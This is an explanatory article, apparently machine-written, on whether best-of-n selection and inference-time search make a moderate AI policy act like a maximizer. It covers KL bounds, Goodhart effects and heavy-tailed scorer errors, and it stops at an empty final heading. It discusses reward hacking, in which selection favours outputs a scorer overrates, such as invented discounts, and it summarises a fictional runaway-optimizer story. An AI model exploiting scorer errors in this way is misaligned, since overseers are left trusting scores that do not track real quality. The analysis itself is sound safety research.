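# Best-of-n selection and inference-time search: do they turn a moderate AI policy into a maximizer?

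## The argument that selection turns a moderate policy into an optimizer

Best-of-n selection and inference-time search can improve a trained AI model's results a good deal without further training, by using more computation when someone runs the model. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n answers from the model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. Inference-time search is a wider family of methods, in which a program may also score unfinished answers or possible next moves and steer the model towards the promising ones. Some people who work on AI safety worry that a model which gives ordinary, good-enough answers when asked once may lose that moderation when a program picks the most extreme of many answers.

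### Policies, samples and scorers

A language model can give different answers to the same request. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to any given request. Researchers call this distribution a policy and each answer drawn from it a sample.

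Suppose an assistant drafts sales emails for a shop. Most of its drafts are polite, accurate and slightly dull. A few are excellent, and a few contain something the owner would not want, such as a discount that does not exist. If the owner requests one draft and sends it, customers will probably get a polite, dull email. The owner could instead use software that generates 64 drafts, uses a second model to predict how much each would sell, and sends the one with the highest prediction.

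The second model is a scorer, which is anything that ranks or accepts candidate outputs, including a person or a set of software tests. A scorer trained to predict which outputs people prefer is called a reward model. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a 2024 work, describes the usual method for language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person prefers, then train the language model to earn high reward while penalizing it for drifting from its original distribution. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become.

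In decision theory, a satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, while a maximizer takes the available option with the highest score. The email assistant on its own behaves like a satisficer, though it need not compare drafts with a threshold internally. With the selection step added, the whole system is by construction a maximizer over 64 drafts. Most of the disagreement is about whether it also comes to resemble a maximizer over all possible emails, which is a much harder question.

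### The argument in five premises

The worry becomes easier to examine as a chain of claims:

1. A trained policy, sampled once, behaves moderately.
2. Deployments add selection by a scorer.
3. Selection moves behavior towards the scorer's maximum.
4. The scorer is wrong in places, and high scores are where its errors gather.
5. So the policy's moderation protects little.

The fifth is the conclusion, but it also assumes that the policy produces the bad options for the scorer to pick.

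Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) states an early version of the worry, possibly the first in this form. AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. It learns to propose moves and to predict the winner. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It then trains its move proposals to match the search's choices. Christiano saw this as a general recipe for making a policy more capable: call it many times to get a better judgment, train it to reach that judgment directly, and repeat. The recipe is safe only if the calling step preserves the policy's good intentions. Christiano wrote that tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment", but that letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might. When a reader asked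 why tree search would fail, another answered that it maximizes a given utility function, and that strong enough optimization of an imperfect function does not preserve alignment. That answer contains premises 3 and 4.

*Tools want to become agents*, an earlier forum post modeled on the slogan that satisficers want to become maximizers, makes a related argument about an AI that only recommends plans. The AI is its owner's most useful resource, so the best plan may well be to use it as an agent. In that case the problem comes from the content of the advice, with no outside program choosing among outputs.

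*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* combines the two ideas in a fictional story. A user asks a text predictor with no goals or memory for a better way to get paperclips, and it returns a short script. The script prompts the same predictor for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. In the imagined bad ending, copies of the script improve it until a powerful optimizer exists "around the model", although the model has not changed. The author stipulates the steps from a fragile script to a runaway system, but the story illustrates well how inspecting a model in isolation can miss what a loop built around it will do.

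### What would make each premise false

The claim that a single sample is moderate is false if training has already pushed the policy to an extreme. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) argues that maximizing reward with no penalty for drifting from the original model unavoidably turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. An email assistant trained that way might write nearly the same high-scoring email every time. Selecting among its samples would then change little, because they would barely differ and the policy would already be extreme.

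The premise that deployments add selection is an empirical claim about products. It is false for any service that sends the first draft, because nothing is selected. It is also false for a service that takes a majority vote among answers, because the vote picks the most common answer rather than the highest-scoring one.

Selection might also leave behavior far from the scorer's maximum. Suppose the email assistant invents a discount in one draft out of 100, and the scorer always ranks such drafts first. With 64 drafts per email, at least one contains an invented discount about 47 percent of the time, so a fault that affected 1 percent of emails now affects nearly half. If the assistant invents a discount once in a million drafts, however, selection raises the rate only to about one in 16,000. The premise can therefore be right that selection moves behavior toward the scorer's maximum but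 badly wrong about how far.

Premise 4 is false where the scorer is reliable on everything the policy produces, as a correct proof checker is for formal proofs. Where the scorer does make errors, they are harmless if they are small compared with the real differences between candidates. Learned reward models often meet neither condition. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) drew up to 4,096 solutions to each of a set of grade-school math problems and kept the one their reward model ranked highest. As the number of solutions grew, the error rate fell at first and then began to rise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* treats this eventual worsening as a general hazard of scaling up best-of-n with an imperfect reward model.

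The conclusion can fail because the policy may hardly ever propose the harmful action. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives the example of a model trained on data from careful human operators who never knock over vases. Its proposals are unlikely to include toppling a vase, whatever objective someone uses to choose among them. A reply to the post grants this but argues that small mistakes matter over many steps. Once a mistake brings the machine closer to the vase than any human operator went, it is outside the situations its training data covered and may behave wildly. The protection is thus stronger for a one-off email than for a long series of actions. Quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, are an attempt to build in this protection.

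### Direct and amortized optimization

Much of the argument over premise 3 depends on a distinction that Beren Millidge brought into the safety debate in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response by comparing options for the case in front of it. Tree search in a board game is the standard example. An amortized optimizer uses past problems and their solutions to learn a function that goes straight from a new problem to an answer. Collecting the examples and learning from them takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. When the email assistant writes one draft, it is using habits it learned this way, while the software that compares 64 drafts is doing direct optimization.

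Direct and amortized optimizers respond differently to more computing power. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem as posed, however little it resembles anything done before. An amortized optimizer arrives at the best possible prediction of what the solutions in its data look like. Millidge illustrates this with a proposal to ask a text predictor for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. Because no such book is in the training data, a better predictor would produce a better imitation of present-day people speculating about it. This has an upside for safety, because a more accurate model should be safer if the data give little probability to dangerous behavior. The main danger is then that the model generalizes wrongly.

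The five-premise argument relies on this contrast. Moderation belongs to the amortized part, and selection adds a direct part whose behavior, with enough computing, can depart arbitrarily far from earlier behavior. Millidge thought advanced AI would most likely be a mainly amortized hybrid of the two, while remaining "highly uncertain". Go programs already combine them, using learned move proposals to start their search and learned evaluations to cut it short. A forum summary of Millidge's post likewise treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. The 64-draft system falls somewhere between them because it chooses directly, but only among amortized proposals.

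A commenter on *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation* compares reinforcement learning against a reward model, with no penalty for drift, to generating many outputs and filtering them with the same reward model, as best-of-n does. The first method optimizes during training and the second optimizes each time someone uses the model, but both optimize for the same scores. Another commenter notes that people can build direct optimizers on top of amortized ones, as they did with early agent programs such as AutoGPT.

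Other comments question whether the policy is safe even before selection. A network good at imitating people who plan may be doing something close to search internally, though one commenter replied that a large collection of learned habits could look the same from outside. I think the strongest objection in the thread concerns the source of the training data.

If developers use extra compute to let an agent explore, its training data will eventually include whatever a direct optimizer would have found, and the agent will learn to do those things without searching for them. An amortized policy therefore stays moderate only as long as its training data do.

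### The dispute over sampling and argmax

On AI safety forums, one group of researchers argues that sampling from a model conditioned on some quality and searching for a scorer's argmax, the option it scores highest, are different algorithms with different outputs. An image model asked for a face returns a plausible one, but searching all possible images for the one that a face classifier scores highest produces an unrealistic image, sometimes mere noise. The other group replies that this failure is exactly the danger, because it shows what happens when someone attaches a strong optimizer to a model that is unreliable outside its training data.

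The second group also has a mathematical argument, which is that conditional sampling already is maximization, with a cost for departing from the model. Write M(y) for the probability that the unaided assistant gives to draft y, u(y) for the draft's score, and Π for a new policy. Choose Π to make the average score minus the KL divergence from M as large as possible. The quantity to maximize is the average, over drafts from Π, of

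u(y) − log(Π(y) / M(y)).

This equals minus the average of log(Π(y) / (M(y)·e^u(y))), and it is largest when Π(y) is proportional to M(y)·e^u(y). The best policy is therefore the old one with each draft's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Strict conditioning is similar, but its factor is one for drafts that meet a condition and zero for the rest. Korbak and Perez formalize this for training, where reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

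The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the second group wanted. The maximization it describes is over whole distributions, and the solution is a policy that still has to be sampled, whereas argmax search maximizes over single drafts. If a draft scores three points higher than a typical one but is a million times rarer, the reweighted policy multiplies its relative probability by e³, about 20, so it is still about 50,000 times rarer than the typical draft. An argmax search that can reach this draft, and finds none that scores higher, returns it every time.

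Penalizing each draft separately for being improbable doesn't help either. One forum participant imagined two ways of getting a 600-token essay in praise of a company from GPT-3, an early large language model. Drawing five essays and keeping the most positive should give something reasonable. Searching all possible essays for the best combination of positive sentiment and high probability might return the word "good" repeated 600 times. Natural essays have so many variants that any single one is very improbable, whereas a repetitive text has few, so it can be more probable. A KL penalty avoids this because it takes into account how spread out the whole distribution is.

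The two groups disagree less when the condition is extreme, because sampling then gives little reassurance. If the email must persuade nine recipients in ten to buy, almost nothing the assistant would normally write qualifies. One participant expected a model conditioned on such a rare event to produce mostly nonsense. Another thought a capable enough model might find something that works, with large effects on the world.

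Best-of-n falls between the two descriptions, and Faria and Smith show roughly where. Under strong assumptions about how scores are distributed, the result of best-of-n resembles the reweighted policy M(y)·e^(u(y)/β), where a smaller β gives scores more weight and β depends on n. If the scores follow a single bell curve, their formula puts β at about 0.45 standard deviations for 64 drafts and about 0.21 for a million. Extra computation brings a sampler with a fixed β closer to the same target, but it moves best-of-n to a more extreme target. Premise 3 is right about that drift, but it is slow, since going from 64 drafts to a million only about halves β. The email sent is also still one the assistant wrote unaided.

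## What best-of-n selection does to a policy's outputs

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs independently from the base policy, which is the policy before selection, and returns the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, but the returned outputs follow a different distribution from the base policy's. The procedure is simple enough that its effect on the policy can be described exactly.

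### The distribution of the winner

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it helps to replace each draft's score with its quantile u, the share of the base policy's drafts that score lower. A draft at u = 0.9 beats 90 percent of what the email assistant would write for the same request. Suppose for now that no two drafts tie. The quantile of a single fresh draft is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it lies below some value t with probability t. The winner of n drafts lies below t only if all n drafts do, which has probability t^n. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density at quantile u:

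n·u^(n−1)

A fresh draft has density 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the density ratio, which is how many times more likely selection makes an output. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) likewise writes the best-of-n policy as the base policy multiplied by a weight that rises with the score's quantile.

Picking the best of 64 drafts makes an email at the 99th percentile about 34 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile about one-twelfth as likely. Only the top 6.4 percent of drafts become more common. The median draft, the sort of email the assistant usually writes, is almost never picked.

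Best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely, because n·u^(n−1) reaches its maximum of n at u = 1. The cap holds even when scores tie, because best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in one draw. This argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the cap also holds when the scorer is broken or malicious. The cap therefore limits how much expected harm one round of selection can add. For example, selecting from 64 drafts can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million fault to at most about one in 16,000. If a system selects repeatedly while it builds an output, the n of a single round does not cap the total increase.

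The scorer also ranks the best-of-n winner above a single fresh draft with probability n/(n+1). All n + 1 drafts come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to score highest, and n of them are in the winner's original batch. For 64 drafts, the win rate is 98.5 percent. This rate measures how the scorer ranks the drafts, not their true value.

### KL divergence and a corrected formula

Each output has its own density ratio. KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

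Suppose the assistant opens half its emails formally and half casually before selection, and 90 percent formally after it. Selection has made formal openings 1.8 times as likely and casual ones 0.2 times as likely. The KL divergence is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If selection had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1 and the divergence would be zero.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post about optimizing imperfect measures, gives another way to read the number. If someone keeps drawing until an output falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Insisting on the top 1/64 of drafts therefore costs log 64, about 4.16 nats. Best-of-64 is gentler, since more than a third of the time none of its drafts is in the top 1/64. Averaging the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) over winners gives

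log n + (n−1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the winner. For 64 drafts, this comes to 3.17 nats.

Researchers long treated the formula as exact. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, used it to calculate the KL divergence of its best-of-n policies. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound.

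A simple counterexample to the KL formula log n − (n − 1)/n is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n, so the better output's probability rises from one half to nearly one as n grows. The KL divergence from the original model can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 3.17 for 64 draws and grows without limit. The formula overestimates the divergence because draws repeat, and once the better output has been drawn, further draws can't improve on it.

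The general proof uses the same idea. Ordered from worst to best, the possible outputs divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as its output's base probability. Drawing an output is then like picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of n points. An output whose segment runs from a to b is selected with probability b^n − a^n. Its density ratio is therefore (b^n − a^n)/(b − a), which is the average of n·v^(n−1) over the points v in its segment. The formula instead uses n·v^(n−1) at each point, as though every point were a separate output. Because x·log x is convex, replacing these varying ratios with their average cannot increase the KL divergence. Summing over the segments gives the bound.

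*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound in a different way and shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and every output has a different score. Tied scores have much the same effect as repeated outputs. Suppose a scorer only passes or fails computer programs, half of them pass, and the system picks at random among those that do. Even with 64 draws, the probability of any passing program can at most double, even if no two programs are alike.

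The formula's error hardly matters for long outputs. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. If no exact email text has a probability above one in a billion, the error for 64 drafts is below 0.00001 nats. The error can be much larger for short factual answers. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was well off at about 20 samples. Because the formula overstates how far selection has moved the policy, it still gives an upper bound.

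### Why each further gain costs more samples

The table shows how these quantities grow. The last column gives the winner's expected score, in standard deviations above the average draft, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Samples (n) | Largest possible density ratio | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Win rate against one fresh sample | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 |
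| 16 | 16 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 4.3 |

John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the expected best score, which weights every possible score by the density ratio derived above. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a convenient approximation, (0.2069·ln ln n + 0.942)^4, for samples of 2 to 100 million. The row for 60,000 corresponds to an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning in tasks such as summarization typically reached 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to match that.

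If draft scores follow a bell curve, the best score rises more and more slowly as drafts are added. Going from 4 drafts to 16 raises it by about 0.7 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 60,000 raises it by about 1.0. Doubling the gain from 64 drafts would take about 400,000 drafts. The gains slow because the curve's upper tail is thin. The share of drafts that score more than x standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so finding one takes roughly e^(x²/2) attempts, and the best of n drafts scores about √(2·log n) standard deviations above average.

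Another method with the same KL divergence could do only slightly better than best-of-n. Mroueh proved that if the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). For a bell curve, σ is the standard deviation. Best-of-64 raises the average by 2.34 standard deviations at 3.17 nats, where the limit is 2.52. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the same limit in a simplified model of training on human preferences. The paper's experiments with language models are also consistent with picking a winner from independent bell-curve draws using noisy feedback.

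The bell curve is still an assumption, and it is hardest to check for the rare outputs that matter for safety. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off after a few samples, then climbs again as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. An email assistant would behave similarly if it had one rare kind of draft that its scorer rated very highly. Tests with 64 drafts would suggest that adding more would have little further effect, but a deployment with 10,000 could behave quite differently.

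### Best-of-n compared with exponential tilting

At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights the policy by exp(score/β). The result is called an exponential tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

A tilted distribution is hard to sample from exactly, because choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Training only approximates the tilt, whereas best-of-n samples exactly from its own distribution with n draws.

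The main difference is that tilting depends on the size of the score differences, while best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 percent and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the middle output from 20 to 50 percent and the best one from 5 to 19 percent. A tilt with the same KL divergence, about 0.42 nats, leaves the middle output near 19 percent and raises the best to about 34 percent. Its average score is 0.32, compared with 0.24 for best-of-4. In this example, best-of-n catches up with tilting only at about 50 samples.

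Best-of-n does much better when the goal is to win comparisons, where only the ranking of outputs matters. Gui and colleagues show that its win rate is almost the highest possible for its KL divergence.

Best-of-n weights each output by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the original policy's outputs that score lower. This equals n·exp((n−1)·log u), so best-of-n is an exponential tilt with log u as the score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this to find exactly when best-of-n agrees with tilting on the original score. If scores never tie, each score must be a constant plus a positive multiple of log u. Such scores have a maximum and a long lower tail, so normally distributed scores don't meet the condition.

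They also prove that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the text's length, approaches zero as the text gets longer. This assumes that the score is a sum of contributions from neighboring pieces of text and that n grows exponentially with length. If n grows at a tenth of a nat per token, a 600-token email would need about 10^26 drafts, so the theorem offers little guidance about n = 64.

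### Why equal KL does not mean equal danger

Best-of-n and tilting differ most at the top of the score range. Best-of-64 makes each draft in the top tenth of a percent about 60 to 64 times as likely, whereas a tilt's multiplier keeps growing as the score rises and isn't capped by a number of samples.

Suppose again that scores follow a bell curve. The base policy writes an email that scores at least five standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million attempts. With best-of-64, about one in 55,000 of the emails it returns scores that high. For a tilted policy with the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, it is about one in 150. The two policies have similar average scores, but the tilted one produces these extreme emails more than 300 times as often. Faria and Smith's approximation of best-of-n by a tilt is therefore more useful for typical winners than for extreme ones. Whether producing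 more extreme emails is good or bad depends on why they score so highly.

KL divergence misses this because it is an average of logarithms. A rare output can become far more common while adding little to the average, and a harmless change of habit can add a lot. If the assistant starts every email with a greeting it previously used in one of every 1,000, the policy moves 6.9 nats, further than best-of-1,000 moves it. If it instead raises its rate of invented discounts from one in a million to one in 100, and changes nothing else, the policy moves 0.08 nats. Best-of-4 moves the policy about eight times as far, but it could raise the rate of invented discounts to at most one in 250,000.

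Gao and colleagues give both kinds of case as reasons not to use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, probably because best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each training step starts from a policy that training has already changed. Within a single method, KL divergence tracked the effects of optimization well, so it is a reasonable way to compare best-of-16 with best-of-64. But to judge how much more likely best-of-64 could make a rare output, the upper limit of 64 times is more informative.

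## What selection does with a scorer's errors

The limits on density ratio and KL divergence hold for any scorer, so they don't determine whether selection improves the output. That depends on the scorer's errors, which are the differences between outputs' scores and their true values. Choosing the highest-scoring output favors outputs that the scorer has overrated, even when the scorer is right on average.

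### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and pick the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who relies on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With the same kind of error in the scores of 64 equally good emails, the top score would be about 2.3 too high on average.

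The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. An error in their original simulation had understated the disappointment (0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of one).

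Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate towards the value the analyst would have expected beforehand. This corrects the forecast but doesn't always change the choice. If the errors are normal and equally large for every email, the adjustment pulls all the scores towards the same average and leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same email. The adjustment can change the choice if the scorer is less reliable for some emails than for others.

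### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. AI researchers use the term Goodhart's law for cases in which optimizing a measure weakens its connection to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. Causal effects require someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial effects require an agent with different goals. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they matter most for best-of-n.

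The regressional Goodhart effect is a more general form of the optimizer's curse. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for high scores on it also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure.

An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when very high scores belong to unusual cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because the scorer learned too simple a rule. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were better, which may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The relationship between the measure and the goal can also change at the extremes, as when an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits.

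*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Bayesian reasoning handles regressional effects fairly well, but extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. Choosing typical outputs avoids extremal effects, whereas strong selection favors atypical outputs.

### Normal errors waste part of the gain

Write an email's score as S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the scorer's error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow bell curves centered on zero. Gao and colleagues show that an email with score s then has an expected true value of

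s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the score is real on average. Symmetry gives the same answer, because V and X play identical roles in the sum.

Suppose true value V and error X each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 drafts then scores about 3.3 points above average, and half of that, 1.66 points, is true value. A perfect scorer would gain 2.34 points of true value from the same drafts, and would need only about 13 drafts to gain 1.66. Selecting with the noisy scorer therefore wastes drafts, but it still helps. With 1,000 drafts, the gain in true value rises to 2.3 points. Even if the error variance were nine times the variance in true value, a tenth of the gain in score would be true value, and the highest-scoring of 64 drafts would be 0.74 points better than average.

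### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal errors do limited damage because extreme values become rare so quickly that a very high total most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that later grew into a conference paper, explains how this changes with the shape of the distributions. If V and X follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a total score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from an even split of 3 and 3 as from an error of 6 on an average email. If both probability densities instead shrink like e^(−√|x|), the lopsided combination is almost three times as likely as the even split. For tails that shrink like e^(−x^c), the lopsided combination becomes the more likely one when c falls below 1.

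A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with power laws and lognormal distributions. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for large x. An average email needs an error above 100 to score more than 100, while an email that is one point better needs an error above 99. The better email is only 3 percent more likely to score above 100, because (100/99)³ is about 1.03. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, the better email would be nearly 15,000 times as likely to score above the threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is therefore almost no evidence of quality.

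Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem. As the threshold t rises, the average true value of outputs scoring above t returns to the average of the base policy. The theorem has four conditions:

- The true value V and the error X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does. A huge total then almost always comes from a single huge error.
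- The tail of V is much thinner than the tail of X. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must approach zero.

The proof compares how often outputs of different true value pass the threshold. Relative to an output with a value of zero, an output with value v passes with weight

w(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The average true value above the threshold is the average of V × w(V), divided by the average of w(V). If w were 1 everywhere, this would be the base average. The authors use a cutoff h, which grows slowly with t, to divide the possible values into four regions.

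For values between −h and h, the error's tail is so flat that w is close to 1, and as h grows this range includes nearly every output. Values below −h are rare, and their weights are below 1. Between h and t − h, passing the threshold takes both a fairly high value and a fairly large error, which is much less likely than one enormous error. Above t − h, the value alone nearly reaches the threshold, but such values are too rare to matter because V has the thinner tail. As t rises, the contributions from outside the range −h to h disappear, leaving the base average.

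The theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to best-of-n. Once the runner-up's score is known, the winner is a random draft that scores higher. The runner-up's score therefore acts as a threshold, which rises with n. With 64 drafts, that threshold is on average the cutoff for the top 3 percent.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have a sufficiently thin tail, such as a normal one. *Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the boundary case in which true value has an upper limit and the error's tail shrinks exactly exponentially. In that case, selection improves true value only up to a plateau.

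With heavy-tailed errors, moderate selection may still help before the gains disappear. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most of their tests, the standard deviation of the true value was twice that of the error, so the correlation between score and true value was about 0.89. True value kept rising with normal errors, but in five of six combinations with lognormal or power-law-like errors, it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the same reversal as a negative correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest scores. A high overall correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that further selection will help.

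Training against a heavy-tailed reward can fail more severely than best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays arbitrarily small, by producing outputs with enormous rewards on rare occasions. This holds even when errors depend on true value. When they gave a small language model a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", training eventually produced text full of it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy tails, though not power laws, best-of-n avoids this failure because its expected reward can grow no faster than a power of log n. The true value of the outputs it selects can still fall back to the base policy's average.

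### Errors that depend on quality

Independence between error and true value also limits the harm that selection can do. Whatever the shape of the error's distribution, the weight w(v) never falls as v rises, so selecting outputs that pass a threshold never favors worse ones. The winner is therefore on average at least as good as a single random draft. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that "catastrophic" was too strong a word for this outcome. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another.

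Another reader found it implausible that the scorer's errors are independent of the true value. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. The scorer's errors there would be largest where the true value is low. The authors agreed that extremal effects like this are probably more important than the regressional ones they had modeled.

Their paper gives an example of how fragile the reassuring result is. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer is exactly right about every output more than one standard deviation from average. For the ordinary outputs in between, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. As selection gets stronger, the true value of the highest-scoring outputs then falls back to zero, the average without selection. A score of 10 could come from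 an ordinary output with an error of 9 or more, or from an exceptional output, which is far rarer. If the scorer made the same large errors about every output, true value would rise without limit. Making it more accurate about the best outputs removes the overestimates that would have helped them win.

Normally distributed errors can even make selection worse than choosing at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that, as n grows, the winner's true value approaches the value at which the scorer's errors are most spread out. If that value is below average, a large enough n makes the winner worse than a random draft.

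For example, suppose half of the email assistant's drafts are sound and half contain a false claim. Sound drafts score 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while false ones score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The scorer ranks a sound draft above a false one 80 percent of the time. With 8 drafts, the highest-scoring draft is sound about 76 percent of the time, and with 64 drafts about 71 percent. With 1,000 drafts it is back to about half, and with 10,000 it is little more than a quarter. Sound drafts usually win when there are few candidates because their average score is higher, but as the number of candidates grows, the top score increasingly goes to a false draft because false drafts' scores vary more.

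### A rare trick that outscores everything honest

A scorer can also be almost perfect and still fail under heavy selection. Suppose a scorer ranks honest drafts in exactly the right order, but ranks any draft that falsely announces the shop is closing tomorrow above all of them. If one draft in 1,000 makes this false announcement, the probability that at least one of n drafts does is 1 − 0.999^n. Whenever that happens, best-of-n picks a false draft, as it did with the invented discounts.

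The table assumes that the true value of honest drafts is normally distributed and that a trick email is 10 standard deviations worse than the average honest draft. For comparison, the last column gives the result for normally distributed scoring errors with the same variance as the true value. Both value columns are in standard deviations above the average honest draft.

| Samples (n) | Chance of picking the trick | Average true value with the trick | Average true value with normal errors |
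|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 | 2.3 |

At 4 or 16 samples, the scorer with the trick gives better results than the noisy one. Its advantage disappears by 64 samples, and at 1,000 most of the emails it selects are tricks. Developers commonly test a reward model by checking which of two outputs it ranks higher. Only 0.2 percent of random pairs would include a trick, so this scorer would be right at least 99.8 percent of the time on such a test.

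Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If two scorers differ only in the quality of the outputs they rank in the top fraction δ, the average true value of the outputs they select can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range. A defect confined to the top thousandth therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

### Which case real scorers resemble

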